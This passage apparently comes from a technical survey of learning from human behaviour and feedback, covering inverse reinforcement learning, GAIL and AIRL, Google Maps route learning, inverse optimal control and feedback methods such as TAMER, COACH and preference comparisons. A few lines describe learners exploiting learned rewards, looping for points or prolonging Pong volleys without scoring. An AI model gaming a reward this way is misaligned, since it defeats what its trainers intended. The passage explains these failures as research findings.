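Economists had already developed nearly the same model by different reasoning. In dynamic discrete choice, which Rust helped found in the 1980s, a researcher infers people's preferences from a series of decisions. The researcher assumes a person who takes action a in state s receives r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a temporary influence that the person can see and the researcher can't. The person always takes the best action, but the choices look random to the researcher.

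If the hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the probability of each action is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the value of a state is V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ). This expression is a smoothed maximum, which approaches the largest Q as σ shrinks. Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy IRL leads to the same equations.

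The two fields explain the randomness differently. An economist might say that the driver who took the back streets had an unobserved reason, such as stopping to buy milk. Other researchers treat such a choice as imperfect optimization or, in the entropy version, as a taste for variety. Behavior alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters for estimating what drivers would lose if the back streets closed, because a driver who used them only by mistake would lose nothing.

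Economists value preferences for the same reason Abbeel and Ng valued rewards, which is that they carry over to circumstances without any data. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past behavior offers little direct evidence of how people would respond to a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would leave most people better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast depends on the assumptions used to choose one set of preferences among the many that fit the data.

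### Solving the task again for every update

Finding the expected features in the two-route example took one line of arithmetic. In a larger task, the program has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem to work out how a noisily rational person would behave under the current weights. It has to solve the problem again after each small change to the weights, whereas behavior cloning doesn't require solving one at all.

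With |S| states and |A| actions, one sweep of the simplest solution method takes about |A||S|² operations. Policy iteration needs fewer rounds, but each takes about |S|³. Dividing each of the cart and pole's four numbers into ten intervals gives 10,000 states. Doing the same for a robot arm with seven joints, each with a position and a velocity, gives 10¹⁴. The original maximum-entropy algorithm also requires a list of all the states and a known P_a, so it can't be used on most robots.

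Some methods reduce the computation. In economics, Hotz and Miller (1993) first estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, the researcher can then solve K + 1 systems of linear equations once, at the start, instead of a new decision problem for every set of weights. However, the estimated probabilities add statistical noise. In robotics, guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network. It runs only a few rounds of reinforcement learning between reward updates, and reweights the learner's trajectories to account for its policy not yet being optimal.

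### GAIL: a classifier as the training signal

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, requires neither the features nor the known transition probabilities. It alternates between training two networks, the learner's policy and a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that takes a state-action pair and outputs D(s, a), the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator rather than the learner.

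1. The learner runs its policy while a computer records the state-action pairs.
2. A training program adjusts the discriminator so that its output is closer to 1 for the demonstrator's pairs and closer to 0 for the learner's.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, with a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.
4. The process repeats until the discriminator can no longer separate the two.

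As Rawat and Rust write the objective, the policy minimizes and the discriminator maximizes

E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy and λ is its weight. Feature matching compares a few totals that a programmer chose. GAIL compares how often each state-action pair occurs, so a flaw that no one thought to write down as a feature can still lower the learner's reward.

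Unlike behavior cloning, GAIL requires the learner to practice, so the learner experiences where its own mistakes lead. Its output is a policy. For a given policy, the ideal discriminator is D = d_E/(d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are the discounted frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner produce a given state-action pair. If the demonstrator produces a pair three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75. If the learner has matched the demonstrator perfectly, D is 0.5 for every pair that either produces, and it no longer favors any of those actions over the others. Before that point, the discriminator's output depends on how the environment turned actions into states during training, so it can mislead a learner whose body or surroundings change.

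### AIRL: separating the reward from the environment

Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL (2018), changes the structure of the discriminator in order to recover a reward that a learner can use elsewhere. It has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and g and h are two neural networks. The last two terms of f have a special property. Over a long trajectory, the discounted γh(s′) at one step cancels the −h(s) at the next, leaving only a term that depends on the starting state. Adding them to a reward therefore doesn't change which policy is best. They give h a place to store information about what lies ahead, so that g can represent the reward itself.

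When the learner has matched the demonstrator, D is 0.5, so exp(f) = π(a | s) and f = log π(a | s). For a noisily rational demonstrator with σ = 1, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). If the dynamics are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state, this difference is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f, with the reward in place of g and the value in place of h. Fu and colleagues proved that, under these conditions and with g restricted to depend only on the state, g recovers the true reward up to a constant.

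In a test on a simulated four-legged "ant", the policy that GAIL had trained failed completely after two of the legs were disabled. A learner with AIRL's reward needed more training, but it could use that reward to develop a new crawling gait.

These conditions are hard to meet. For example, a driver may dislike a sharp turn even when it leads to the same place as a gentle one, so the reward depends on the action. In that case, g and h can offset each other without changing the fit. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, in which Lee and colleagues resolved this by setting the payoff for leaving the series to zero and assuming that nothing follows it. This determines h, which can then be used to work out the reward for reading another chapter. The solution requires an option whose value the researcher can justifiably assume, and a folding robot may not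 have one.

### Routes in Google Maps

Rawat and Rust consider the Google Maps route model the largest published use of IRL. They report that it has 360 million parameters, was trained on 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) gives the same parameter and trip counts, with another 10 million trips for validation, but the worldwide result applies only to driving.

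Accuracy was the share of trips for which the model's best route exactly matched the traveler's. The comparison model used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The 24.1% gain was for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which were tested in nine metropolitan areas because no worldwide data existed for them.

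The road network had about 200 million states, so solving the forward problem at every update was the main obstacle. Barnes and colleagues compressed the network, split the world into regions with separate reward models, and shortened the calculation. Their algorithm treats the traveler as noisily rational for the first few steps and then assumes the best route to the destination, which a standard search can find with little computation. With ten noisy steps, the algorithm produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method. The final model still took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

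The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference to accuracy. In the driving tests across nine areas, the hand-tuned model matched 42.7% of trips, and the new algorithm matched 45.5% with a simple linear reward. When the reward model combined a neural network with a separate parameter for each road segment, the new algorithm matched 50.3% and maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1%. The segment parameters often corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large positive reward that canceled the mistake.

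A reward function with 360 million parameters is not succinct, but it is far smaller than a table of actions for every destination would be. It is also more convenient than a learned policy, which would have to run at every step of every route. Google can calculate the reward of every segment once, store it, and run an ordinary route search for each request.

The demonstrations came from people using the app's navigation, so its existing suggestions probably influenced some of the choices that were treated as evidence of preference in training. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travelers want. The rewards carry over to new destinations, as advocates of IRL would expect, but less well to new regions. Accuracy fell when Barnes and colleagues used one region's reward model to predict routes in another.

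## Recovering a cost function in control theory: inverse optimal control

Google's route model works on a network of separate road segments, whereas an engineer controlling a robot arm or an aircraft deals with positions and speeds that vary continuously, and usually has equations that predict how they respond to a force. Inverse optimal control (IOC) looks for a cost function under which the observed control of such a system is optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy, looked for the criteria that would lead to it, and found them in some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with a single control input.

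### Kalman's question

Suppose x is a system's distance from its target, u is the control, and dx/dt = ax + bu. If a is positive, the distance grows when nobody intervenes, as the tilt of a pole does. A linear controller applies u = −kx, where the gain k determines how hard it pushes back. An engineer can choose k by trial and error, without writing down a cost. Kalman asked when such a controller is nevertheless the best possible one for some cost of the form

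∫ (qx² + ru²) dt,

where q ≥ 0 is the weight on distance and r > 0 is the weight on effort.

For known weights, the lowest achievable cost from x is px², where p is the positive solution of the Riccati equation, 2ap − b²p²/r + q = 0. The best gain is k = bp/r. To work backward from the gain, we can substitute p = rk/b into the Riccati equation and solve for the weights:

q/r = k² − 2ak/b.

With a = b = 1, a gain of 3 implies q/r = 3. A gain of 1.5 also stabilizes the system, since it makes dx/dt = −0.5x, but it implies q/r = −0.75. A negative q would make it desirable to be far from the target, so no cost with non-negative weights explains this controller. The totals for a system that starts at x = 1 show why:

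| Gain k | Total squared distance, ∫x² dt | Total squared effort, ∫u² dt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A gain of 2 takes less total effort than a gain of 1.5 and keeps the system closer to the target. The controller with the lower gain applies less control at first but has to keep applying it for longer. A gain of 3 takes more effort than a gain of 2 but keeps the system even closer to the target, so it is the better choice under some cost weights.

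Kalman's condition also covers systems with many state variables. It requires that feedback not magnify the effect of small changes in the system itself at any disturbance frequency, from a steady push to a rapid vibration. The condition is |1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω, where L(iω) describes how a signal of that frequency changes on one trip around the feedback loop.

In the example, a steady push of size d moves the resting point to d/(k − a). If a rises by 1%, the resting point moves by about 0.5% when k = 3, so the feedback halves the effect of the change. When k = 1.5, the resting point moves by about 2%, so the feedback doubles the effect and the controller fails the test. A controller that passes also has a safety margin. Every optimal gain in this example is at least 2, twice what stability requires, so the gain can fall by almost half before the system becomes unstable.

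The gain determines only the ratio q/r, because weights of 3 and 1 produce the same behavior as 30 and 10. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States*, proved a similar result for larger systems. If the dynamics are known, the recordings are varied enough and some technical conditions hold, the recordings determine the weights on states and controls up to a common factor. Their method also estimates an unknown target, but only the parts of it that affect the cost. For example, no recording can be used to recover a cart's target position if the cost doesn't depend on the cart's position.

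### Two ways to find the weights

An arm is a nonlinear system, because the pull of gravity depends on the joint angles and moving the forearm also exerts a force on the shoulder. For such systems, researchers usually list candidate costs, such as total squared torque, and assume that the person minimizes a weighted sum of them. They then look for the weights, much as Abbeel and Ng looked for weights on known features.

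The bilevel method has one optimization inside another:

1. A program chooses trial weights.
2. It solves the control problem for those weights to get the best trajectory.
3. It measures the distance between this trajectory and the recorded one.
4. It adjusts the weights and returns to step 2 until the distance stops shrinking.

The residual method avoids solving the control problem. At an optimum, no small permitted change to the trajectory can lower the cost. Pontryagin's conditions express this as equations for continuous time, and the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions do so for a trajectory divided into steps. The researcher inserts the recorded trajectory into these equations and chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying them.

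Suppose someone records the controller with a gain of 3, so that x = e^(−2t) and u = −3x. Pontryagin's conditions use an extra variable λ, which measures how much a small increase in x would add to the future cost. They require

2ru + bλ = 0 and dλ/dt = −2qx − aλ.

The first equation gives λ = 6rx. Substituting this into the second leaves a mismatch, or residual, of (2q − 6r)x, which is zero for every x when q = 3r. This agrees with Kalman's formula. Setting both weights to zero would also remove the residual, so researchers add a rule, such as requiring the weights to sum to 1.

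### Speed and noise

The residual method can replace thousands of control problems with one least-squares problem, but it works poorly on noisy recordings. For a moving arm, its equations involve accelerations, which a computer has to estimate from successive positions. If a camera records a joint angle every 0.01 seconds with independent errors of about 0.1 degrees, the unsmoothed accelerations have errors of about 2,400 degrees per second squared. That is more than three times the peak acceleration of a joint that turns smoothly through 60 degrees in 0.7 seconds, which is about 700 degrees per second squared.

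More data may not help, because the noise enters the coefficients that multiply the unknown weights. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) notes that it generally biases least-squares estimates. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (2022) describes the residual methods as statistically inconsistent, which means their estimates need not approach the true weights as the number of recordings grows.

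Noise can also hide a constraint. If an elbow has reached its limit but the recording shows it half a degree short, the standard equations omit the limit, so the stop looks like the person's preference. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2023) presents a correction for imperfect demonstrations and proves that its estimates are consistent for linear systems with quadratic costs, linear constraints and noise that averages to zero.

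The bilevel method is less sensitive because it compares whole trajectories and considers only those that are optimal for some set of weights, but it is slow. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) shortened the computation by searching for the weights and the trajectory together. Their program keeps the trajectory close to the recording while requiring it to satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. On a simulated two-joint arm, it averaged 0.55 seconds, compared with 8.24 for a standard bilevel program.

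It also recovered the arm's movement well with noise of up to 10 degrees, whereas earlier tests had found large errors in the residual method at 0.1 degrees. But at some noise levels, it recovered the right movement with the wrong weights. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to candidate costs, such as those for joint velocity and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), that favor similar movements. Their program leaves out limits on torque and joint angle. They consider this acceptable for ordinary movements because people rarely reach those limits.

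### What cost explains a reaching arm?

Researchers have proposed many cost functions for human arm movements, and several of them predict nearly the same path when a person reaches for a point. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, therefore asked 20 people to reach for a vertical bar 2.5 meters tall, which they could touch at any height. Each person looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it, 20 times from each of five starting postures. Most people consistently chose a similar height from a given posture.

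The eight candidate costs were hand jerk, joint jerk, joint acceleration, torque, change in torque, mechanical work, neural effort, and path length in a space that accounts for kinetic energy. Berret and colleagues used the bilevel method to find one set of weights for each person that would fit all five postures. A single evaluation could take minutes, and the whole analysis required solving about 10,000 control problems. The best match combined mechanical work with squared joint acceleration, which suggests that people were saving energy while keeping their joints moving smoothly. This combination reproduced the average movements better than any single cost.

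A mixture of costs should usually fit at least as well as any one of them, since it can give that one all the weight. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, another reaching study, reports an average hand-path error of 5.5 cm for a mixture of three costs and 6.2 cm for the one based only on the geometry of the movement, a difference that was not significant. The other two costs had errors of 11.4 and 15.5 cm. These results count against the two poorer costs, but give little reason to prefer the mixture to the best single cost.

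The inferred cost also depends on the list of candidates. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, reanalyzed five movements by one of Berret and colleagues' participants with a different list of seven costs. A new cost, the hand's distance from the bar during the movement, received the largest weight in four of the five movements. The size of a weight depends partly on the units of its cost, so this does not prove that distance mattered most. But because the two lists give different accounts of the same data, neither analysis can establish that people minimize the cost it identifies.

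Dahmani and colleagues compared the bilevel method with a faster one that calculates how the best trajectory changes as the weights change. The faster method took 27 seconds on average, compared with 100 for the bilevel method. Both had average errors of about 4 degrees in the joint angles, but for the movement that started from one posture, the errors were 9 degrees with the faster method and 20 with the bilevel one. They suspect that their list of costs lacked one needed to explain that movement.

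People may also change their priorities partway through a movement. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the weights on seven costs to differ between phases of a reach. This flexibility also gives the model more ways to fit a movement with the wrong weights. One safeguard is to test the weights on other people. *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (2025), a study of walking with 15 candidate costs, describes finding the weights from one person's leg and testing them on the same leg of another person.

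### How much of a movement is enough

A robot working beside a person might need to infer the person's goal before the person finishes moving. The usual residual method needs the whole trajectory, because each action also depends on what comes later. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by also estimating the influence of the unseen future.

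Suppose there are r candidate costs, n state variables and m controls. Jin and colleagues combine the KKT equations for the observed steps into

H [ω; λ] = 0,

where ω contains the r weights and λ contains n numbers that summarize the effect of the unseen future. The matrix H, which they call the recovery matrix, depends only on the dynamics, the candidate costs and the observed steps. Its rank is the number of independent equations it contains:

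- If the rank is r + n − 1, only one solution remains, apart from its scale. If the true costs are on the list, this solution gives their weights, and the irrelevant costs get zero.
- If the rank is lower, other solutions also fit, and further steps may rule them out. They won't help if two sets of weights on the list explain the entire trajectory.
- If the rank is r + n, no set of weights fits, so the list is missing a cost that matters.

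Each step adds m equations, so the program needs at least (r + n − 1)/m steps, rounded up. Two steps can be enough for a system with one state variable, one control and two costs. A simulated two-joint arm with four state variables, two controls and two costs needs at least three.

In practice, noise makes the rank hard to judge, so the program waits until one solution fits much better than the rest. The arm's one-second movement had 2,000 steps. On average, the program needed 65 steps at the lowest of three noise levels and 289 at the highest, with errors in the weights of less than 0.2%. Adding four irrelevant costs at the middle noise level raised the number of steps needed from 101 to 414. These tests assumed that the arm moved optimally and that its dynamics were known, so they are weak evidence of how soon a robot could infer a real person's goal.

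### When the dynamics are unknown

*A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for recovering a cost function without knowing the linear system's dynamics. The method first estimates the controller's gain from a single recorded trajectory. It then searches for dynamics and cost weights that would make this gain optimal and reproduce the trajectory. The paper formulates this search as a convex problem, which has no inferior local solutions, and proves that the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k iterations. In simulations, the method converged about ten times as fast as an established alternative.

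Without a model, however, even the ratio q/r may be impossible to recover. In the recording with a gain of 3, x shrinks as e^(−2t), which shows only that a − 3b = −2. Both a = b = 1 and a = −0.5, b = 0.5 satisfy this equation, but the first pair implies q/r = 3 and the second implies q/r = 15. Yu and colleagues accept this ambiguity and look for any combination of dynamics and weights that reproduces the behavior. Such a combination can predict more of the same behavior, but may be wrong about what the controller should do after the system changes.

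### How IOC differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Some researchers, including Jin and colleagues, use the names IRL and IOC interchangeably. The paper on guided cost learning, an IRL method, has "deep inverse optimal control" in its subtitle. According to Li and colleagues, some researchers regard IRL as IOC with partly or completely unknown dynamics. By that definition, Yu and colleagues' method would be IRL, and Google's route model, which uses a known road network, would be IOC.

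The clearest differences between IRL and IOC are in customary practice. Rickenbach, Arcari and Zeilinger (2023), in *Time Dependent Inverse Optimal Control using Trigonometric Basis Functions*, note that IRL researchers often work with discrete states and actions, while IOC researchers typically use conditions for optimality or stability. IOC methods also usually start from continuous states and known equations of motion. GAIL does not need these equations.

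IRL researchers often discount future rewards, but Kalman's cost counts all times equally, and this difference can change which controllers are optimal. The gain of 1.5, which is not optimal for any undiscounted cost, becomes optimal with q/r = 0.75 if we multiply the cost at time t by e^(−t). With heavier discounting, even a controller that lets x grow forever can be optimal, so control engineers have a reason to check stability separately when they use a discounted cost.

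IOC and IRL are the same problem, finding the weights that make the demonstrations optimal, when they use the same dynamics, candidate costs and treatment of the future. When demonstrations are imperfect, the methods can give different answers because the bilevel method finds the weights whose optimal trajectory is closest to the recording, while maximum-entropy IRL finds weights that make the recording probable.

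Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, combined the two approaches. Their program updates the weights by a maximum-entropy rule, but uses an optimal-control solver to generate the trajectories it compares with the demonstration. It accepts an update only if the resulting trajectory comes closer to the demonstration in features or cost. The program converged in two to six rounds on three simulated tasks in which a point had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles.

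## Judging what the learner does: scores and comparisons

Imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control all need recordings of someone doing the task, whereas evaluative feedback needs only someone who can judge how well the learner does it. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, give two examples where this matters: a robot with too many moving parts for anyone to steer with simple controls, and a simulated helicopter that takes an expert to fly. A beginner who can't hold the helicopter steady can still see when it wobbles.

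Judging also takes simpler equipment than demonstrating. A demonstrator needs controls that suit the learner's body, such as a steering wheel for a van or a headset for a robot arm. A judge can use the same two keys, for approval and disapproval, with a van, an arm or a game of Tetris. The judge doesn't have to explain the verdict, which helps when they can tell that something went badly but not why. Knox and Stone argued that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one, but they based this on intuition, not measurement.

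Finally, a judge can respond to the learner's current faults. Someone scoring ALVINN's own driving could have disapproved as soon as the van drifted. Once the drifting stopped, they could have judged how sharply it steered. First training a program such as TAMER on demonstrations can give the judge something to approve of from the start.

### TAMER: predicting the person's score

TAMER, the program that students trained with key presses to balance a pole, is short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a version for tasks that move too fast for anyone to score each action separately. One test was Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car in a valley has to roll back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. The car takes a new action about every 150 milliseconds.

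1. The person watches the car and presses the keys. At each step, the program adds up any presses since the last step to get a score, h. If h is zero, the program learns nothing from that step, because the person may have looked away or finished training.
2. The program spreads the score over recent actions. In Mountain Car, it assumes that people respond 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action they mean, with every delay in this range equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.
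3. The program compares the score with its prediction. The model is a weighted sum, Ĥ(s, a) = w·f(s, a), where f lists features of the state and action. If F is the average of these features over the recent actions, weighted by credit, the prediction is w·F. The program then changes the weights to w + α(h − w·F)F, where α is a small step size.
4. In the next state, the program calculates Ĥ for every available action and takes the one with the highest value.

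The program doesn't need to experiment at random. If it takes a bad action, the person's disapproval lowers that action's predicted score until another action has a higher one. This stops working when the person doesn't know about the best action.

TAMER chooses actions using only the next score it predicts, because Knox and Stone assume that the person giving scores has already considered each action's consequences. Rolling backward takes the car away from the goal, but someone who understands the task will approve because it builds up speed. Their score already includes the value of what follows, so adding up future scores would count that value twice.

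Adding up scores can also teach the learner to repeat a loop of actions instead of finishing the task. Suppose a person trains a virtual dog to walk to a door, giving +2 for each step toward it and −1 for each step away. A dog that maximizes its total score can step forward and back forever, gaining 1 point per round trip, and never reach the door. MacGlashan and colleagues note that earlier studies had found such "positive reward cycles" in programs that treated human feedback as reward.

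Other experiments suggest that people don't intend their scores as rewards to add up. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) describes a virtual animal-training task that tests whether teachers expect a learner to treat feedback as a reward to maximize or as a comment on an action. People's feedback fit the second interpretation better, both when they judged isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later compared the same two hypotheses in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* and again favored the second, that feedback is communication.

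### Tetris in 2008

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, where the program chose a final position for each falling piece. Nine people trained it, including four with no background in computer science. By the third game, it cleared about 66 lines on average. Programs without a teacher learned much more slowly. One took 120 games to reach 50 lines, and others showed no improvement in their first 100 games.

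But some of the slow programs ended up far better. One that used a genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, whereas most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think the program could improve further. The trainers had also practiced on two earlier runs, which the three games don't include. Knox and Stone suspected that the program itself, particularly its small, constant updates, limited its performance. A weighted sum of features such as column heights may also be too simple to capture how a person scores a move.

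The Mountain Car results followed a similar pattern. The cars that 19 people trained did better at first than a self-taught program tuned for a run of 20 attempts, but the program caught up after about five attempts. The cars with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the program.

### When praise fades

TAMER's regression works best if people always give an action in a given state about the same score. Knox and Stone expected people to raise their standards as the learner improved, so they chose a model that could keep adjusting to new scores. But if a person praises good behavior less once the learner has mastered it, these adjustments can make the learner unlearn that behavior.

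MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure in a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still in front of the ball, then taught it to drive forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

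Suppose TAMER had predicted a score of 5 for staying and 3.5 for driving. A single press gives a score of 1, so the regression lowers the prediction for staying, perhaps to 3, which is below the prediction for driving. The trainer meant that the robot was still doing the right thing, but the mild praise had the same effect as a correction.

### Scores as evidence that an action is right

One way to avoid this is to ignore the size of the score and treat it as evidence. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced a program called Advise, in which a person labels actions "right" or "wrong". It assumes that the person knows the best action but that each label is correct only with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

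C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one "right" makes the probability 80%, two make it 94%, and three make it 98%. With a less reliable teacher (C = 0.55), three make it only 65%. For the robot in front of the ball, another "right" can only raise the probability that staying is correct.

Advise works alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. It multiplies each action's probability of being best according to the person's labels by its probability according to the learner's own experience. Suppose there are two actions, and the learner's experience gives going left a 70% chance of being best. The person has labeled going right as correct once, which gives it an 80% chance if only one action can be best. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for left and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for right, so the learner goes right with 63% probability.

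A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values. Δ is a number, but it measures confidence. Ten "right" labels raise the program's confidence that an action is best without implying that the action is ten times as good.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a performance scale where 0 is the level of the same learner without feedback. When the teacher labeled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, and the best of three methods that turn labels into rewards or values scored 0.58. In Frogger, Advise scored 0.45 and the best of the three scored 0.16. When the teacher labeled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored highest in Frogger but scored below two of the other methods in Pac-Man. The teacher was a computer program whose errors were random,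 as Advise assumes, so the experiment can't show whether people's labels also depend on how the learner has been behaving.

### Scores as improvement on current behavior

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for scores that do depend on the learner's behavior. They interpret a score as an estimate of the action's *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a now and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the learner usually does.

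Suppose that staying in front of the ball leads to a return of 10 and driving forward leads to a return of 4. The advantage of staying shrinks as the robot learns to stay:

| How often the robot stays | V | Advantage of staying | Advantage of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | +3 | −3 |
| 90% | 9.4 | +0.6 | −5.4 |
| 99% | 9.94 | +0.06 | −5.94 |

A person who scores this way will praise the robot warmly at first and hardly at all later. COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

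Δθ = α · h · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s),

where the gradient ∇π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more probable and α is a step size. Any positive score therefore makes staying more probable, and a score of zero changes nothing, so the person can stop praising the robot without undoing the lesson. Dividing by π(a | s) compensates for the fact that the learner tries some actions less often than others. If scores equal advantages on average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected return.

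The advantage can also change sign. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 once the learner nearly always takes the best one. A person might reasonably praise the middle action in the first case and criticize it in the second, but if Advise received both labels, they would cancel out.

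MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach their robot five behaviors, each in under two minutes. The trainer's controller had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The program applied a score of +1 or −1 mainly to the last second or so of behavior, halving an action's share for every 0.45 seconds further back. For +4, the share took almost four minutes to halve, so pressing that button rewarded nearly everything the robot had done in that session. The trainer used +4 in a technique borrowed from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow a ball, then using the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarding the whole sequence. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at this one and at another that combined two lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave the kinds of feedback that COACH was designed for, so the test doesn't show how well COACH works for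 other people.

The virtual-dog experiment by the same researchers only partly supports their interpretation. An action that the learner always takes has an advantage of zero, yet people criticized dogs that had taken the same mediocre route all along. These people may have been comparing the dog's behavior with the route they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) can behave suboptimally whether scores represent rewards, judgments of the policy or advantages, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). They proposed an episodic variant and proved that it converges for all three, which is useful because a new teacher is unlikely to know which kind of score a program expects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019)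 makes COACH less dependent on hand-designed features by extending it to learn from raw pixels in the game Minecraft.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Asking for comparisons avoids part of this dispute. A person who becomes stricter during training should judge both clips in a pair more harshly and still prefer the better one. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found them much easier to give consistently than scores.

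To learn from comparisons, a program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the person as noisily rational. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

For returns of 3 and 2, this is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 73%. Returns of 4 and 2 give 88%. Returns of 103 and 102 give 73% again, because only the difference matters. This is one source of ambiguity in rewards inferred from comparisons. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

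The program fits the reward model to make the person's choices as probable as possible. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person prefers the first clip, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they prefer the second. In the second case, the program makes a larger change to bring the two predicted returns closer together. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

Christiano and colleagues run three processes at the same time:

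1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this behavior and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the policy uses the updated model.

Unlike TAMER, this method adds up predicted rewards over many steps, so the policy can take an action with a low immediate reward to reach a better state later. The comparisons also have to continue during training. When the researchers collected them only at the start for the video game Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, so the volleys went on indefinitely.

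To make the loop more robust, the researchers train several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and average their predictions. They ask people about the clips on which the models disagree most, a crude method that did worse on some tasks than choosing clips at random. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Without this assumption, one careless click on an obvious pair could distort the model.

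With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward. Each comparison took people three to five seconds. Depending on the task, their answers were between half and fully as efficient as answers a computer generated from the true reward, although each result with real people came from a single run. The backflip took 900 comparisons. Atari games were harder. In Q*bert, the learner never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

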